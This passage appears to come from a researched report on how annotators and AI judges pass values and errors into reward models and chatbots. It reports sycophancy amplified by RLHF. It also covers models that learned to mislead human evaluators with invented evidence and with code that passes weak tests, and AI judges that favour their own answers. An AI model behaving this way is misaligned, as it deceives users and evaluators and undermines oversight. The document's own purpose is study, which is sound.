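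A bias in a reward model also doesn't always reach the chatbot. Ryan and colleagues had the reward model for the chatbot Starling score answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. The reward model ranked countries much as Americans do in Gallup polls, with a correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll. But the chatbot's ranking stayed close to that of its base model, probably because questions like these came up too rarely in training for the reward model's preference to have any effect. An annotator's prejudice may likewise never pass from the reward model to the chatbot if no training prompt brings it out.

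A later paper, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), scored seven open reward models on Pew questions and found that they best matched people in the American South with less formal education. The models ranked groups in fairly similar orders, which suggests a shared cause, such as web text or common datasets. But the closeness of the match varied more between models than between groups. The overall match with PRISM participants ranged from 0.73 for one model to 0.93 for another. The liberal, educated slant found in certain OpenAI models in 2023 therefore doesn't hold for tuned models in general.

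*Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that reward models are biased against African American Language and that little is known about who annotated most reward datasets. Without that information, nobody can trace the bias to particular annotators.

### Did African annotators teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

The best-known claim about annotators' influence is that ChatGPT's use of "delves" came from annotators in Africa. A Guardian newsletter suggested this in April 2024, on the grounds that the word is more common in varieties such as Nigerian English. "Delves" was 68 times as common in medical abstracts in 2024 as in 2020, apparently because scientists were writing with ChatGPT.

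Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, checked the International Corpus of English, which has samples of English from many countries, and found no variety in which the words ChatGPT overuses were especially common. This is weak evidence against the claim, because most of the samples contain only about a million words. In 2020, all forms of "delve" together appeared about once per million words in medical abstracts. If people in one country used the word three times as often, their sample might contain three instances, which could also happen by chance.

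OpenAI's survey of InstructGPT's contractors doesn't support the claim either, since it included only one African, though OpenAI may have hired differently for ChatGPT.

Words of this kind seem to enter during tuning. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward had the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue thousands of medical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51 times in the tuned model's. Tuning includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the annotators' taste.

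Juzek and Ward therefore tested people's preferences directly. In their first experiment, 201 people in India chose between abstracts with and without words that ChatGPT uses especially often. Participants disliked abstracts that had "delve" in the first sentence and otherwise showed no clear preference. Some may already have known the word as a sign of AI writing.

In the second experiment, the researchers recruited 400 people in lower-income countries where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa. The researchers left out "delve" and other notorious words. They dropped nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. In the remaining 4,039 judgments, participants chose the abstract with more of the words the tuned model favors 52.4% of the time.

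Even such a slight preference, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.10, could have a visible effect. If training reaches the best solution of the objective given earlier, the gap multiplies the odds that the model writes the preferred version by e^(gap/β). With β at 0.1, the odds rise 2.6-fold, so a model that had written the version with more of these words half the time would now write it 72% of the time.

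But the experiment had no American or European group, so it can't show that Africans like these words more than other people do. If Americans also chose those abstracts 52% of the time, replacing African annotators with American ones would change nothing. Juzek and Ward suggest that the annotators' youth could explain the preference, since most of these words were already spreading before ChatGPT. Or people who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. In that case, equally rushed Americans would teach a model the same habit.

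The evidence so far suggests that annotators may well have a slight preference for such words, but none of it ties that preference to Africa. Similar claims about other writing habits have even less support. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) argues that human feedback is probably the main reason models overuse the "not X, but Y" construction, but acknowledges that this is an inference, because its measurements don't compare models before and after tuning.

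### Values from pretraining

A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, so it may already favor some values before it is trained on any comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading reward models for such biases by having each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama favored words about individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success". The underlying language models showed the same difference before any preference training.

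The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same comparisons for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed during training. With a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. It mostly closed only with about 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others even with that much data.

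Anthropic's constitutional AI experiments used well over 100,000 human comparisons, so a real project can collect as many as worked for Llama and Gemma. But the tests on those two models covered single words and mainly one contrast in values. Christian and colleagues expect that more data may be needed to overcome differences in many values at once.

The base model also affects the chatbot directly, because reinforcement learning starts from it and penalizes moving away from it. The table uses the two reward gaps from the landlord example, +0.62 and −0.41, with β set at 0.5. It applies the same odds formula to a model that starts out writing the two letters equally often and to one that starts out writing the stern letter 90% of the time.

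| Stern letter before training | After training with old annotators | After training with new annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 31% |
| 90% | 97% | 80% |

In the second row, the new reward model scores the threat higher than the stern letter, but the chatbot still writes the stern letter four times out of five. So the chatbot's behavior doesn't necessarily reverse when annotators' preferences do. A smaller β would give the feedback more weight.

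Annotators may still influence the trained model. Christian and colleagues kept the comparisons fixed and changed the base model, so their experiment couldn't detect the effect of changing annotators. Ali and colleagues changed the annotators and found consistent effects across seven base models, which suggests that feedback shapes a model in ways that pretraining alone does not. The two teams measured different traits, so their results don't show whether the annotators or the base model has more influence.

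A developer could find out by training each of two base models separately on comparisons from each of two groups of annotators, then comparing the four resulting chatbots. Outsiders who notice that a new version of a chatbot has different values can't separate the causes in this way, because the developer may have changed the base model, the annotators and the AI judges at once.

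## How do skill, pay and working conditions change the errors in human feedback?

Annotators pass on their mistakes as well as their values. Experts make fewer mistakes on difficult material, but even skilled people accept wrong answers that sound convincing. Researchers have hardly measured how pay, distress and time pressure affect errors, although there are good reasons to expect that they do.

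### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose 80% of annotators would choose the stern letter to the landlord over the threatening one if they read both carefully, but careless clicking flips one choice in five at random. Annotators then choose the stern letter 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the reward gap that best fits their choices shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. The reward model still learns to score the stern letter higher. Random errors mostly cost the developer money, because it needs nearly four times as many comparisons to establish the preference with the same confidence.

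Errors that annotators share are worse than independent ones. Suppose a factual question has two answers, one correct but cautious and the other wrong but confident. Half the annotators check the facts and choose the correct answer 90% of the time. The result depends on how the other half choose.

| Annotators who don't check | Share choosing the correct answer | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 70% | +0.85 |
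| Choose the more confident answer | 45% | −0.20 |

In the second row, the reward model scores the wrong answer higher, and collecting more comparisons from the same people would only strengthen the error. Reinforcement learning then makes that answer more frequent. Under the odds formula used earlier, with β at 0.1, a model that gave the confident wrong answer 5% of the time before training would give it 28% of the time afterward.

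Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human feedback makes a model more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Light training increases sycophancy if answers that agree with a user's false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. Under heavier training, a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can matter more than the average. The effect nearly disappears if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, because training then has few such answers to reinforce.

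### Long, confident and flattering answers

Annotators tend to slightly prefer longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest difference in length between chosen and rejected answers. In *Cheems* (2025), a project to build Chinese reward models, annotators favored the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large.

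RLHF can turn this slight preference for longer answers into a strong one, according to research reviewed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Removing the preference can cause other errors, because a longer answer sometimes contains more of what the user needs. Two methods of making reward models ignore length more than doubled the models' failures on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

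A confident tone is a more serious problem because it can hide factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to write either assertively or cautiously and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The researchers also labeled a sample themselves for comparison. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They also marked more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers.

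Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with other crowdworkers' overall quality ratings. This alone doesn't show bias, since confidence may be justified in good answers. But factual errors lowered quality ratings much less than refusals did, probably because refusals are obvious, while facts take effort to check.

Evidence that annotators reward sycophancy is more mixed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer the annotator chose. But no single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about six percentage points, and annotators also favored truthful answers.

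Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers a user's misconception with two replies, one that corrected it and one that agreed persuasively. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. When the researchers had it pick the best of 4,096 replies from a model told to be sycophantic, it picked a sycophantic one about 75% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. A perfect judge would have had to do so only 25% of the time. Reinforcement learning increased some kinds of sycophancy in Claude 2, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so the annotators' comparisons can't be the only cause.

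More recent work suggests that annotators like flattery less than these results imply. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to score how much answers in three datasets agreed with the user. They also recorded whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with a correct claim isn't sycophancy. In the table, the gap is how often the preferred answer agreed more with the user minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

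| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The largest gap in the last column is for Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on answers to their own questions. A user who describes a quarrel with their sister has a stake in being told they were right, unlike a hired annotator judging a stranger's quarrel. This may explain part of the difference, but the datasets also differ in their instructions and their mix of questions. If the users' stake is the main reason, replacing paid annotators with ordinary users would make sycophancy worse.

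Annotators could teach a model to flatter even if they never reward flattery. If most users in a dataset make correct claims, annotators will rightly prefer answers that agree with them, and the reward model may learn to favor agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking how many users' claims are correct and rebalancing the data before training.

Reward models can also add their own biases, which better annotators would not necessarily correct. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's choices with those of four reward models trained on public preference data. The reward models favored flattering answers about as much as people did, but their preferences on jargon and vague statements differed greatly from people's.

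### Wrong answers that convince skilled people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when training exploits these weaknesses. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People judged whether the answers and programs were correct, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Most of the 35 people who judged the story answers were teachers, writers, editors or college students, and ten computing and engineering students judged the programs. They earned more money for correct judgments.

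After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but their mistakes were more convincing. With a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, the share of wrong answers about stories that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The share of incorrect programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The story model had learned to invent more convincing evidence, including plausible statistics. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests people tried. In one case, its program passed all of a person's tests but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set and was easier to recognize as wrong. People put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing more tests.

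In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the original paper's training. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500, which left out the information needed to answer more than 85% of the questions. The reward model received none of the story. The language model therefore had little chance to learn the right answers, and the reward model could only reward arguments that sounded good.

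When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the tests on people. In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues argued that hiding the story from the reward model imitated real annotators, who don't have time to check every answer against a long text.

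The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It is better evidence of what happens when whoever gives the feedback can't check the answers, which is increasingly likely as models take on harder work. It also doesn't measure the effect of time limits, because everyone who judged the same kind of answer had the same limit.

### Where experts do better

Experts are most useful when generalists share a mistake. In the earlier warfarin example, most people without medical training might prefer the answer that misses the emergency, and polling more of them wouldn't help. If each has a 60% chance of choosing wrongly, a majority of three will choose wrongly 65% of the time. A vote among generalists may be enough to correct careless slips. If each of three people errs independently 20% of the time, the majority errs about 10% of the time, and three judgments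 cost $3.90 at the crowdworker's price, compared with $10 or more for one from an expert.

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on labels from different kinds of annotators. For the easy task, annotators read sentences from German restaurant reviews and recorded which aspects of the restaurant, such as food or service, each sentence praised or criticized. For the hard task, they also marked the exact words that named each aspect. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, including those of a Llama model trained on each set of labels.

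| Annotators | Agreement with one another, hard task | Trained model, easy task | Trained model, hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 32 | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 51 | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| AI model | 90 | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | only one person | 86.4 | 71.5 |

The expert's labels barely helped on the easy task but gave a clear advantage on the hard one. Part of that advantage may come from familiarity with the researchers' conventions, since the expert was a doctoral student who had worked on the original dataset and was revising its existing labels. A different model, which learned from examples in its prompt, did better on the hard task with the AI's labels than with the expert's.

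The study also shows why agreement among annotators is a poor measure of accuracy. The AI's repeated attempts agreed with one another far more than the students did, but its labels trained a worse Llama model. Annotators can agree because they are all right or because they all make the same mistake. Low agreement also doesn't necessarily mean that the final labels are wrong. Two students misread the guidelines for the easy task and marked every unmentioned aspect as neutral, which sharply lowered agreement in their batches, but majority voting kept most of their errors out of the final labels.

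Experts can also do badly if the developer asks for their judgment in the wrong form. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had practicing lawyers evaluate AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting an indemnification clause. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three responses to each task, using prompts designed to make some better than others. When lawyers compared two responses, their choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time. When they scored responses with rubrics written by other legal experts, the match was 54.2%, hardly better than chance. Comparing also took less than half as long as scoring.

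The lawyers may have had good reasons to reject the intended order, so a mismatch isn't always an error. But both methods were judged against that same order, and the rubrics did much worse. A rubric can omit qualities that an experienced lawyer recognizes but finds hard to list, such as persuasiveness. Developers who now pay professionals to write rubrics may therefore lose some of the judgment they are paying for. Yang and colleagues didn't test generalists, so their results don't show how much the lawyers' training helped.

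An expert who disagrees with the crowd isn't necessarily right. The safety specialists in the DICES study, for example, may only have been applying a stricter policy. Relying on experts is easier to justify when judging a drug interaction, where a doctor knows something the crowd doesn't, than when judging whether a joke is offensive.

### Pay, time, distress and language

Paying annotators by the task gives them a reason to hurry. Someone who earns $1.30 per comparison makes $15.60 an hour if each one takes five minutes, and $39 if each takes two. This incentive seems to affect how people work, since some of Anthropic's red-teamers reused templates to go faster. It is unclear how much the incentive affects the accuracy of comparisons, because none of these studies tested the same task under different pay schemes.

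People hurrying because of low piece rates probably look for the same things, such as length, neat formatting and a confident tone. If so, low piece rates would increase shared errors, which developers can't correct by buying more comparisons as they could with random slips. A developer could test whether piece rates have this effect by randomly assigning annotators to hourly or piece-rate pay and giving both groups some comparisons with known answers.

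More time doesn't always make annotators more accurate. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* were more accurate with the faster method, and Wen's evaluators did worse on the trained model's programs despite spending longer on them. Time matters most when an annotator can use it to check something. Three minutes is enough to compare the tone of two letters but hardly enough to verify a claim against a 5,000-token story.

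The psychiatric diagnoses among Sama's former moderators don't show whether distress made their decisions less accurate. Distress can impair concentration, which would add random errors. People who see violence all day might also become numb to it and start to mark milder examples as harmless. Because moderators would share that error, a safety classifier trained on their labels would learn it.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful. If exhaustion makes annotators less consistent, it might also make a safety classifier trained on their ratings too permissive. But the study didn't show that exhaustion or distress caused the inconsistency.

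Annotators working in a second language may also make errors because they miss sarcasm or an implied threat, or rely more on how polished an answer looks. But weak English doesn't explain the main biases described here, because Hosking's crowdworkers and the people who judged Wen's story answers were all native English speakers and still trusted confident mistakes. Moving the work from Nairobi or Manila to the United States would not by itself remove that problem.

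### When annotators rely on AI

Some feedback that developers buy from people comes partly from chatbots. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts and estimated, from keystrokes and the text, that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In later experiments, they estimated the share at around 30%. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making it harder to copy and paste reduced it by about half.

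These figures probably don't apply to preference comparisons. A chatbot saves a lot of time on writing a summary but little on choosing between two short answers, which takes one click. Writing an ideal answer or a rubric is more like writing a summary, and professionals who do that work have much better chatbots than the ones available in 2023. Developers can forbid outside help but have trouble enforcing the ban. Donhauser and colleagues banned it but couldn't rule out that some students and crowdworkers had used a chatbot.

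Annotators who consult the same chatbot make the same errors instead of independent ones. Suppose 60% of annotators would choose the correct answer on their own, but 30% of all annotators ask the same chatbot, which chooses the wrong one. The correct answer's share falls to 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, and the reward model learns to prefer the wrong answer. The developer has also paid human rates for judgments it could have bought from an AI judge for a few cents.

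Annotators can defer to AI without cheating when the developer shows them its suggestions, as in automatic pre-labeling. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labeled the themes in conversations about community life and the pandemic. Five people judged each of 200 quotes from New York. A majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed when they couldn't see its suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could. This tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees is called anchoring.

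Annotators' deference to GPT-4's suggestions also made the labels look more reliable. The five annotators unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, but 38% when the interface had already highlighted them. GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers graded it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The number of quotes labeled with the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19, enough to change an analyst's conclusions about why people got vaccinated.

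GPT-4's suggestions may have included some themes that people working alone had missed, so not every change was necessarily an error. The crowdworkers felt more confident with its help. But they were no faster, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions, and saving time is one of the main reasons to show suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues didn't test experts, who might be more willing to overrule a model, and they didn't test comparisons of chatbot answers.

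A developer can measure anchoring by hiding the AI's suggestions from annotators on a random sample of items. If annotators agree with the AI much more often when they can see its suggestions, the developer should count much of that data as AI feedback, even though a person approved every label.

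## What values and errors does AI feedback bring in?

An AI judge's judgments depend on the instructions its developer wrote, the text it learned from in pretraining, and the people who gave feedback on earlier models. A judge can pass on the preferences of annotators who stopped doing this work years ago. It also has biases of its own, such as ranking its own answers too high, and can repeat them in every dataset it labels.

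The instructions matter most when they are specific. If a principle forbids threats, an AI judge should choose the stern letter to the landlord, whatever its pretraining data contained. If the principle is to choose the letter a wise and friendly person would send, the model has to decide how angry such a person would get. Coyne points out that when annotators only extend the designers' judgment, the designers have no reason to keep a verdict they think is wrong. This applies well to the rule against threats but poorly to the principle about a wise and friendly person, because the designers haven't decided how angry that person would be.

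In such cases the model relies on its training. Christian and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma favored different values before any preference training, and AI judges built on them probably keep some of that difference.

### Feedback that outlasts the annotators

Most AI judges are chatbots, so people's judgments have already shaped them. In one version of constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues had the judge reason in writing before it chose the less harmful reply. This judge was a model already trained on crowdworkers' comparisons of helpful answers, so their idea of a good answer could influence the harmlessness data, although none of them had judged that data.

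Ending a contract with annotators doesn't remove their old judgments, which can also move between companies. Three of the four preference-tuned models that Ryan and colleagues tested had learned from GPT-4's judgments, so anything OpenAI's annotators had taught GPT-4 could reach other groups' models.

A preference that a model inherits from its AI judge may fade or grow over successive generations. If each new model kept 80% of its judge's preference, about half would remain after three generations. But reinforcement learning can enlarge a preference. In the earlier example, a 52% preference for certain words led a model to use them 72% of the time. The outcome depends on how hard the developer trains the model and how much new human feedback it adds.

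Models can pass some traits to other models through seemingly unrelated data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the numbers and trained a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In similar experiments, a model that gave harmful answers passed on that tendency.

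The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different base models. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If two models start from the same weights, a small step toward imitating any of the first model's output also moves the second model's weights toward the first's. The numbers contain no reference to owls that a human reviewer could find and delete.

This is a concern for developers who have one model write training data for its successor, as Anthropic does with Claude, if the two models share a base model. The finding is weaker evidence about preference comparisons, because the owl experiments used text that the first model had written, whereas a comparison passes on only a choice between two answers.

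### Own answers, first answers and long answers

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team answer 620 questions that US physicians had asked about patient care. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. All eight models had this bias, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The gap was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

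The gap probably arises because a model draws on the same learned information and style when it judges as when it writes. If it has wrongly learned that a drug is safe to take with warfarin, it will write that and then mark the answer as correct. Better writing can't explain the gap, because the comparison is between different judges' rankings of the same answer. Loyalty doesn't explain it either, since telling judges who wrote each answer slightly weakened the bias. Ansari and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI judges gave higher ratings than people did to text the judges could easily predict.

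The model being trained usually writes both candidate answers, so the judge has no answer of its own to favor. It may still favor the one closer to what it would have written, which would make the trained model drift toward the judge's style and mistakes. The same concern applies to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies judges that never score their own output and cites 2025 research showing that judges favor models that behave like them.

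Judges also favor answers because of the position they appear in. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* by showing them each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. The table shows four of the judges. Its last two columns show how often each judge agreed with human experts about which chatbot answer was better, excluding ties, and how often it identified the correct answer on a harder test with objective solutions.

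| Judge | Chose its favored position | Agreed with human preferences | Identified the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.4% | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.5% | 82.5% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 69.2% | 81.0% | 64.5% |

The four judges matched human preferences almost equally well but differed greatly in how well they recognized correct answers. A developer who checks only a judge's agreement with annotators could easily choose one that often can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

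Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed little in Norman and colleagues' test, where it chose its favored position 54.1% of the time. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare summaries, swapping their order affected its verdict on 908 pairs. In 794 of them, it chose whichever summary came second both times. Even a strong model can be unreliable with long documents. On one dataset in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 55.6% of pairs when the order changed.

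Averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, cancels most of this bias. If a judge always picks the second letter to the landlord, each letter wins once. The resulting even split won't skew the reward model, but the developer has paid for two judgments that don't show which letter is better.

The evidence on whether AI judges favor longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges and found a strong preference for longer answers in cheap models and none in the most capable ones. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, when people rated two answers equally but a judge picked one, it picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. The figure was 79.4% in Spanish and 53.6% in Yoruba, a West African language. Length may matter mainly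 when two answers are otherwise equal, an effect that a correlation across all pairs could miss.

A developer can't measure such a bias from the judge's verdicts alone. If longer answers keep winning, they may be better or the judge may favor length, and either would produce the same verdicts. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* recommends collecting a few trusted labels, or controlling how answers are presented so that the two explanations predict different results. For example, the developer could show the judge the same content at two lengths.

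### Whose opinions do AI judges match?

Studies of older models found that their judgments matched some groups better than others. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) collected ratings from 1,096 people in 87 countries on whether short texts were hateful or described acceptable behavior. The models and datasets it tested, including GPT-4, mostly agreed best with people who were Western, white, college-educated and younger. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments with LLMs* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models' ratings of politeness and offensiveness with those of Americans. Most models' ratings were closer to those of white participants than to those of Black or Asian participants.

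A model that agrees more with Western, college-educated people could have learned to do so from web text or from annotators' feedback. People in this group write a large share of the text on the web, and many of the early annotators also belonged to it.

Developers might try to bring an AI judge's ratings closer to a particular group's by telling it to answer as a member of that group, say, a 60-year-old woman in Manila. Sun and colleagues found that such instructions didn't reliably work and sometimes moved the ratings further away. Expert roles may not work much better. In a preliminary test, He and colleagues found that agreement between two AI annotators depended more on which models were used than on which expert personas they were given.

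*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) gives two reasons to expect models to imitate identity groups poorly. First, web text rarely includes its author's identity, so a model learns about a group partly from what outsiders write about it. Second, training rewards the model for predicting likely text, so the model tends to produce a group's most typical answer and lose the variety within the group.

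The researchers tested this on four models and 3,200 people, covering 16 identities. Some people answered questions as themselves, while people outside their group answered by imitating them. For several identities, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the group's own answers. The models' answers were also less varied than people's. Describing the identities differently and sampling more varied answers reduced these problems but didn't remove them. The models were already old when the study appeared, so current ones may imitate people better, though they still learn from text that doesn't identify its author.

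This loss of variety would distort a reward model even if the imitation matched the group's majority opinion. Suppose 60% of a group prefers the stern letter to the landlord, but a model told to answer as a member chooses it 95% of the time. A developer who simulates 1,000 members gets a reward gap of 2.94 instead of 0.41, so a narrow majority looks almost unanimous. This can be worse than having no data on the group, because the developer may believe the group has been consulted.

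### One judge's mistake, repeated

Suppose a polite phrase common in Kenyan English sounds rude to some other English speakers, and the correct labels for 1,000 comparisons in a dataset depend on recognizing it as polite. If 5% of annotators misunderstand the phrase, about 50 of those labels are wrong, and the reward model can still learn from the other 950 that it is polite. If an AI judge misunderstands it, all 1,000 labels may be wrong. The reward model could then learn to penalize the phrase, even if the judge is more accurate than the annotators on the rest of the dataset.

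The same holds for milder preferences. Suppose each judge, human or AI, has a lean, which is how much more or less it favors apologetic answers than the developer wants. Leans average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If n judges each do an equal share of the work, the standard deviation of their average lean is

10 · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where ρ is the correlation between any two judges' leans. It is 0 if their leans are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

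| Who judges | Correlation between leans | Typical size of the average lean |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 0 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 people | 0 | 0.3 points |
| 1,000 people | 0.25 | 5.0 points |
| One AI judge | not applicable | 10.0 points |
| Five AI judges | 0.6 | 8.2 points |

The correlations are made up, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Hiring more people helps a lot only if their biases are unrelated, and running one AI judge on more data doesn't help at all. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of ranking methods that handle biased judges by collecting more comparisons.

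Using judges from several companies, as Ansari and colleagues recommend, helps less than it would if the models erred independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies.

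Letting AI judges discuss their answers can hide their errors. When Tseng and colleagues had three models discuss how to label texts in finance, law and biomedicine, the models became more accurate and ended in almost complete agreement. But they often agreed on a wrong label, sometimes even when one model had started with the right label. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its answer, whether or not it was correct. A developer who saw only the final labels would have little sign that some were doubtful.

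### Choosing between safety proposals

AI judges do worst where nobody can look up or compute the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher felt confident and saw a clear difference.

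In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favorite 60% of the time, while other researchers chose it an estimated 77% of the time. Most of the other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The lowest score was about 41%, but with only 92 pairs, one of the 19 models could easily score that low by guessing.

Some of Fable 5's errors were systematic. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often did so anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. Swapping the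 order of the proposals also moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

The researchers' preferences are an uncertain standard. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. A commenter on a LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought both the researchers and the models needed more time and resources. Giving Fable 5 more reasoning raised its score from 48% to 60%.

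Models do much better when experiments can prove them right or wrong. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, with another model writing the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score using less than half as much computing for experiments. So the low scores on TASTE don't show that models lack research judgment in general, but they are a problem for AI feedback, because developers most need a judge for questions that no experiment or automatic check can settle.

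### Consistency, audits and harmful material

An AI judge can be consistent and still biased. Supporters of AI feedback can point out that people are biased too, and that AI judges are more consistent. Many AI judges give nearly the same verdict each time they see the same input, while some participants in PRISM gave the same answer very different ratings on different occasions. But a judge that always chose the first answer would also be perfectly consistent, and its verdicts would be useless. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two judges with the strongest position bias, gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts.

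A better argument is that developers can audit an AI judge far more thoroughly than they can audit a workforce. They can swap the order of the answers, pad one of them, rewrite it in Nigerian English or change the user's stated religion, then run the judge again on thousands of pairs. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments in five weeks. At the crowdworker's price of $1.30 per judgment, that many human judgments would cost about $700,000. Annotators might also remember the earlier version of a pair. However, rewriting the judge's instructions doesn't always remove a bias, as the models' excessive focus on the question in TASTE shows.

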